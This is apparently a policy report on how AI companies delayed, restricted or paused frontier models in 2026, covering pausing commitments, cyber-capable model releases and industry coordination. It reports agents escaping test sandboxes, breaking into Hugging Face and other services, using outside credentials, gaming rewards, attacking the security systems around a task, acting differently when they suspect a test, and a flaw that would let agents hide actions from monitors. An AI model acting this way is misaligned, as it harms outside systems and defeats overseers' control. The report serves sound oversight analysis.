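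In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the British research institute GovAI considers the reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI thinks that being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice. But it fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

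### Seoul, OpenAI and the value of an escape clause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The text made no exception for cases where competitors were less careful. But each company chose its own threshold and judged its own compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking the promises. Several signatories had published nothing by the deadline.

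In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

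OpenAI's exception is easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's conditions because it begins with a rival's release, which everyone can see. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until it confirms that the rival has released something dangerous, so they remain in place while it is uncertain. Anthropic must delay only once it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, much of it concerning unreleased models and private security measures. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack this information, which leaves it free to continue.

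One company's use of an escape clause can also trigger another's. If a company with no safeguards releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may lower its own protections to a level still above that company's. Anthropic may then conclude that its competitors no longer have strong safeguards, so its duty to match them lapses. The industry would become less careful without any company breaking its word. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully would limit this, if OpenAI applied it strictly.

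Whether an honest conditional promise is worth more than a doubtful unconditional one depends on what it makes others do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all of a company's rivals will be careful when a dangerous capability arrives. If the company would pause only in that case, either promise leads to a pause 30% of the time, but only the conditional one is true. If the embarrassment of breaking an unconditional promise would also make the company pause 20% of the time when rivals are careless, the unconditional promise leads to a pause 44% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2).

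The conditional promise can still do better than the unconditional one if rivals believe it and become more careful in response. If it raised the chance that they were all careful from 30% to 45%, the company would pause 45% of the time, and its rivals would be careful whenever it did. Anthropic would add that the pauses lost by dropping the unconditional promise had little value, because pausing alone may leave the world less safe.

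But rivals will respond only if they can tell whether the company is keeping its promise. When Anthropic does not pause, they cannot easily tell whether the conditions for pausing were unmet or it preferred to go on. The purpose of the promise also seems unsettled within Anthropic. The policy attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, while Karnofsky, writing for himself, says he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right, a promise to match careful competitors will rarely matter.

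### Pausing together

A joint pause would remove the fear that competitors will keep going. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, along with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
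4. The developer investigates the capability and adds safeguards while the pause lasts.
5. Developers resume when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

If competitors also paused work on similar models, a company that found a danger would fall behind them much less than if it stopped alone. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett do not settle how dangerous is sufficient or which models count as similar, and companies would have most reason to disagree on these questions.

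The scheme would also give up existing benefits. Developers would have to restrict access to similar models already on sale and avoid publishing the weights of frontier models, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. A company might avoid running a test if it expected failure to take its products off the market. Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip tests, and suggest protecting employees who report this or giving an outside body the right to inspect documents and interview staff.

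The paper describes four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. Developers could also sign an agreement to pause, or all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the strictest, the law requires the tests and the pause.

Antitrust law is a major obstacle to the agreements because it might prohibit a joint pause even if the motive is good. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party, such as the shared auditor, could pass on the warning so that developers need not deal with each other directly. This might help, but courts have treated rivals who coordinate through a middleman as conspirators, so a contract in which everyone promises to stop on the auditor's signal could still be risky. Companies would face much less legal risk if a law required them to pause, so the proposed legal thresholds matter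 even to developers who would like to pause voluntarily.

### Boards and trusts

A company can also try to bind itself by giving power to people who do not profit from its growth. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and can appoint a majority of its board. If Anthropic wants to proceed with a risky model largely because competitors' models are already dangerous, its policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report. This requirement covers the argument that replaced the old promise. In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

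But the trust cannot veto changes to the policy. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect, so employees, customers and governments may have no time to object. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without its members' consent. If Anthropic needed the trust's approval and had to give several months' notice before weakening the policy, the promise would be considerably harder to abandon, and Anthropic could still correct mistakes.

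Even a board with the legal power to pause development may be unable to use it. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The directors had the right to do so and no duty to maximise investors' profits. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. They had dismissed him because they no longer trusted him, not to force a pause, but directors who tried to stop a profitable model could face the same threat from employees whose shares depend on it for their value.

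## Restricted release of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model whose hacking ability they thought too dangerous to sell to everyone. They gave that ability to selected security teams first, while the public waited or got a version that refuses most hacking work. This delays only access, so it is much easier to promise than a pause. The company can still use the model itself and charge the customers it selects.

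OpenAI first tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, because it feared people would use the language model to mass-produce fake news. It released a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

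According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic let 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. It gave the same access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to sell the model generally, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

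The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found good reason for caution. It built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to do so. In April it reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

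On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the safeguards that a general release would require, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either.

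One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said that its safeguards were now robust enough. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners, but classifiers send requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model. Anthropic had some evidence that the safeguards were robust, because outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on any request, without finding one. But the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards on 2 June, but outsiders could not check what had changed in a week, which is a usual problem when only the promiser judges whether an end condition has been met.

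Within weeks, the American government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to both models. Someone had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic still trained a better classifier, and later restored access.

In October Anthropic merged its partner list into a three-tier programme, described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The lowest tier is for teams defending their own systems, the second for organisations that test security by staging attacks, and the third for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic and the American government jointly review applicants for the third tier.

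Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how much the tiers unlock. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage attacks five times each. With the safeguards applied to public users, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. The model completed 4 attempts with the lowest tier's safeguards and 34 with the second tier's.

Anthropic released the latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. They again share one underlying model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls Fable's safeguards strong enough for all users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, up from 78.3% for the previous version. Fable's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early use, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives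 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, Fable users had fewer harmless requests blocked even though the capability withheld from them grew.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed the "critical" rating, which it had never given to a model before.

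Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes experts testing Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. One attack could run commands on a person's computer when they opened a web file in the browser.

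In its earlier framework, OpenAI promised not to develop models further if they still posed critical risk after safeguards. It went ahead with Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient. In tests that used known jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI also relies on classifiers and monitors risky accounts.

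OpenAI began the general release of GPT-6 Astra in early September but withheld its advanced hacking functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get them. After that, OpenAI planned to extend access to Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders in its programme for security professionals. A higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for confirming that attacks work and for more advanced research, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November, OpenAI gave Daybreak Red customers first access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rates Critical.

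OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep this kind of promise. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, and those sales would suffer if attackers could buy the same tool. The public also got most of Astra's other abilities immediately, but waited nine weeks after Mythos Preview for Fable 5. However, because OpenAI withheld functions instead of the whole model, keeping those functions from attackers depends entirely on the safeguards.

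### What defenders repaired

Companies that could fix their own code did so quickly. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By May, Anthropic and its partners had found over 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to the first progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

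The number of reported flaws then grew much faster than the number of repairs. Partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey (CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives only one figure for repairs, just over 9,300 patches, based on data from 33 organisations.

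Progress is easiest to follow in open-source software, where Anthropic publishes a running count.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November ones from Anthropic (2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532. If Anthropic reported no more flaws and maintainers kept patching at that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458.

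That probably overstates the danger, because some reports are wrong or trivial. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. But false reports also take up the time of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

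VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, while Anthropic counts 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register. Anthropic counted every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, even if they never answered the report. Anthropic's number is the better measure of whether software became safer, but it is still small. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

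### How long the head start lasts

Defenders keep their head start until attackers can use an equally good model without safeguards. Fable 5 therefore did not end that head start in June, provided its classifiers held.

Rivals caught up quickly. At the end of April, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, practically the same as Mythos Preview's 3 of 10, given so few attempts. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting it achieved little, though the UK results suggest that Mythos did lead briefly.

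Open-weight models matter more because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, and in December the UK institute put the gap at four to eight months. By those estimates, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between July and December 2026. The estimates measure general ability, though, and the gap in hacking could be different. Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would give its first partners a head start of 8 to 14 months.

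Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, was among the models that reproduced the disputed Fable demonstration. Anthropic says the demonstration did not require Mythos-level skill, so this does not prove that open-weight models had caught up. Once they do, restricting access will mostly hold back defenders. Some security researchers already say that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced defensive tools, and it had admitted about 200 by June.

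### The case against delaying release alone

A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Otherwise, the delay would widen the gap between the AI they have and what the public knows about it. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model and fifteen weeks before it released Fable 5.

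The argument concerns future models that can do AI research by themselves. If a company used such a model to build its successor, and the model had harmful goals that nobody had noticed, it could pass those goals on. A safety test before the successor's public release might then come too late, because a sufficiently capable system could fake good behaviour, influence the decision to release it, or escape. The dangerous moment would be the start of internal use. Delaying public release would also leave most people unaware of what was coming, concentrate power in one company, and keep the best models from outside safety researchers. The author thinks programmes such as Glasswing miss most of the benefits of a public release.

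The post also includes much of the counterargument. Public release lets rivals use a model for their own AI research or train on its outputs, which could speed up the whole race. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback. Delaying release also reduces misuse in the short term and might be a first step towards delaying internal use and development.

The author thinks Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training, because the risk of catastrophe from models at that level is quite low. That may be true, but attackers could seriously damage hospitals and water companies without causing a global catastrophe, and in April Anthropic did not have the classifiers it later put on Fable. A nine-week delay therefore seems reasonable. The objection to delaying release will become stronger as models take over more of their developers' research. Companies could partly address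 it by promptly publishing what their internal models can do, though people may not take such reports seriously until they can try the models.

### Hazards that arise before release

Restricting who can use a model cannot stop it from doing harm while its developer trains or tests it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause damage without a malicious user, including during internal development. During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

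Anthropic has tested for similar behaviour in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Help Net Security adds that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so they may behave worse when they don't think they are being tested.

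OpenAI reports a similar improvement for Astra. It set traps in difficult hacking tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI cautions that these figures come from tests run without its hacking safeguards and do not describe normal use. It also based the test on the Hugging Face attack, so the test may miss other ways a model could exceed its task.

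The risks of theft and of internal use in AI research also remain. The AI Futures post recommends that companies publicly release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research, but Anthropic followed the reverse order with Mythos.

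## The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its agents through a hacking test that it had meant to seal off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026), apparently to get a better score. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack hurt nobody and did little financial damage. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for limits could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

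Over the next few months OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, cancelled a release and postponed a new model. No law required these decisions, so they are some of the best available evidence of what AI companies do when restraint is expensive.

### OpenAI's two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided, one kind of work at a time, what could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until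 28 August.

Smaller training runs, tests and sales of existing models continued, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. The company used the slowdown to isolate its research systems from the internet and to monitor far more of its training. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and it will keep using that power after the slowdown ends.

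The new safeguards did not stop a research model from exploiting a configuration error and gaining limited access to the internet on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and internal use of its most capable models that involved tools, a much broader pause than the one in August. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports the decision alongside other accounts of agents getting out of control. Some agents collecting data from American government websites had gone beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

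During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company says it did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

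OpenAI announced this on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

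In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6 Cyber in November. Shelving a release means giving up sales, but a model that exceeds its authorisation is a worse product, so OpenAI may also have had ordinary business reasons for the decision.

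### Anthropic's paused training and postponed model

Anthropic had similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times because another organisation's test environment had mistakenly been open to the internet. Days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

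Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company then stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused training on the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of scored tasks on which a model practises. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

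Anthropic had evidence that bad training environments make models dangerous. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Fixing the environments therefore seems a sensible use of a pause, though Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause of the incidents.

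Anthropic had also slowed down before the summer. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. These steps probably made its models safer, but rivals did not know about the slowdown and so could not respond to it.

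Anthropic's clearest delay came on 30 November, when it moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January 2027. Mynavi News reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic's security and safety work is not good enough by then. Smaller research projects continue. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first, but that companies should now slow down enough to proceed safely.

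Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, though it can still use the model for security and safety research if it judges the model safe for internal use. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model before it helps build its successor.

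This addresses the AI Futures post's worry about internal use, but the wait is short. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using in February, the wait would have ended by 10 March, four weeks before the public knew the model existed. Researchers could have kept using the previous model during the wait, so under the trial Anthropic loses only what the new model could contribute beyond the old one in a fortnight. Amodei calls the trial a first step and wants the law to require a considerably longer wait.

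### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay had proposed that commitments like these be verified by embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company but belong to an independent organisation. Some regulators already place supervisors among a bank's own staff in a similar way. Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators continuing "employee-like access", whatever other companies did. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, report incidents, and publish their main findings without the company editing them. Within days, OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

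Negotiating the details was harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

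On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing material (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

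Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan when Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* covered the announcement in October.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, calls the original commitment excellent but thinks it has not fully held up in practice. He blames the cost and annoyance of protecting intellectual property, even for a company with nothing else to hide. The problem is real, because a new training method may be both a valuable secret and dangerous. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other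 companies, though the company generally tries to share it when the risk justifies it.

Withholding the architecture matters less for checking a delay than for judging whether a model is safe. METR's staff can find out whether a model's pretraining has begun without knowing how the model works, provided that the systems they can see record it. They might be able to check the 14-day wait in the same way. That would be much better than relying on Anthropic's word, and METR takes no money from AI companies. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and no law requires it to keep them.

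Evaluators need time even when they have good access. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that, when writing and redacting the report, they considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team at Anthropic is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compares this with large banks, which get whole teams of examiners.

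Evaluators also lack reliable tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to design tests whose results show how a model will behave in any other setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not show how badly its models might behave in the July incidents. Evaluators may therefore be unable to tell whether a company waited long enough, even if they can confirm that it waited.

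### What the delays cost and who could check them

| Step | Main cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of training for release, and a longer delay to its largest run | Very little, since OpenAI announced the pause afterwards |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of most advanced work | OpenAI announced it while it was under way, but reported its end three weeks late |
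| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | Whether the model is on sale, but not whether staff use it |
| Anthropic's paused environments | Several weeks of its riskier training | Mostly Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks on its next model | Possibly the start date, through METR |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model's help with capability research for two weeks | Possibly its internal use, through METR |

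Neither company has said publicly how much its delays cost, although OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The most serious consequence may be that competitors catch up. If Bostrom is right that the leader is only a few months ahead, a six-week delay could use up a substantial part of that lead. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Google restricted access at first, but OpenAI could still see a competitor moving ahead while its own most advanced work was paused.

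Anthropic's stock-market listing in November adds to the pressure. A private company can explain a delay to a few large investors, but shareholders in a public one can sell as soon as its next model is late. Employees with shares would lose money if the price fell, and the people best placed to warn about AI stand to make trillions from it. Months before the listing, The Next Web pointed out that the company had filed for it four days after releasing a version of the model it had withheld on safety grounds.

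Yet Anthropic announced its longest delay in the same month as the listing, so the pressure was not overwhelming. A listing might make some of its announcements more believable, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. This is Schelling's point about the right to be sued, though here the threat of a lawsuit protects investors and not rivals. That threat would also do little to hold Anthropic to a delay if the company openly changed its mind.

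Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. A long pause in AI development could therefore hurt many people who have never bought anything from an AI company, which would make it hard for a government to insist on one.

### Calls for coordination and the case against slowing down

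Many people inside the companies want governments to help. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter dated July 2026, has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The letter warns that automated research could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and notes that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

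The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. This helps explain how people with such different views could sign, since someone who thinks a slowdown is premature can still want the option. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials.

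On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord contains four voluntary measures, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent outsider assess their safety practices. The accord does not specify how the outside reviews should work, so a company could hire a friendly reviewer for a narrow task and claim to have complied.

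In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary cooperation with AI companies because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to get in the way of that, according to Fortune (2026). He later signed a version of the order without a ceremony. In September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

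Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can hold back a product it thinks is faulty on its own, but it may still release a model too early, because its customers don't bear all the harm if the model attacks somebody else's systems. Zuckerberg's example also concerns a delayed launch, whereas Amodei worries about what happens while companies are still building their models.

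### Costly signals or short delays

Rivals can learn about a company's intentions from a delay only if a less careful company would not have made the same choice. OpenAI's pauses do not easily meet this condition, because any company whose agents had broken into other businesses would have wanted to fix its systems, if only to avoid lawsuits and more bad publicity. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security made a similar point in October when he called models going rogue "an actual business risk". The pauses therefore show that OpenAI will stop after an embarrassing failure, but not that it would hold back a hazardous model that had behaved well so far.

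Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence because no single accident forced its timing. But in February the company had abandoned its earlier promise to pause regardless of competitors, and nothing prevents it from abandoning the new schedule too. The delay is also short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and gaining that much time would take roughly nine to seventeen six-week delays.

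The real gain from each delay may be even smaller, because a training run that starts late can partly catch up by using better methods. The estimate Carlsmith cites implies that such methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about 11% in six weeks. Anthropic has moved some of the people who might develop them to safety work, which should reduce this effect, but its smaller research projects continue, as do its competitors' projects.

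The more hopeful reading is that short delays let companies test each other's intentions without risking much, like the small alternating gifts Schelling recommended. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because companies have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees either company will take enough time. It also reports that OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, who might otherwise have helped decide when to resume.

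Companies have copied each other's less demanding steps. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators within days, and the White House accord then extended a weaker version to four more companies. Anthropic distinguishes between one company choosing safety over speed and coordination across the industry, which it says should be verifiable. Its own delays are unilateral. They may persuade a rival that Anthropic is sincere, but there is still no agreement on how long the rival should wait in return.

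## Proposed American rules for slowing frontier development

A law could make every American developer wait at the same time, so no company would have to fear that a domestic rival was using the delay to get ahead. It would also avoid the antitrust risk of a voluntary joint pause. Amodei conceded in September that some useful kinds of coordination on pace are legally difficult and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A company's board also could not amend a law the way it can amend the company's own safety policy.

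Some of the proposals made in the second half of 2026 would restrict how companies use new models in research, while others would limit how capable a model may become or how much computing power companies may use to build the next one.

### A wait before each model helps build the next

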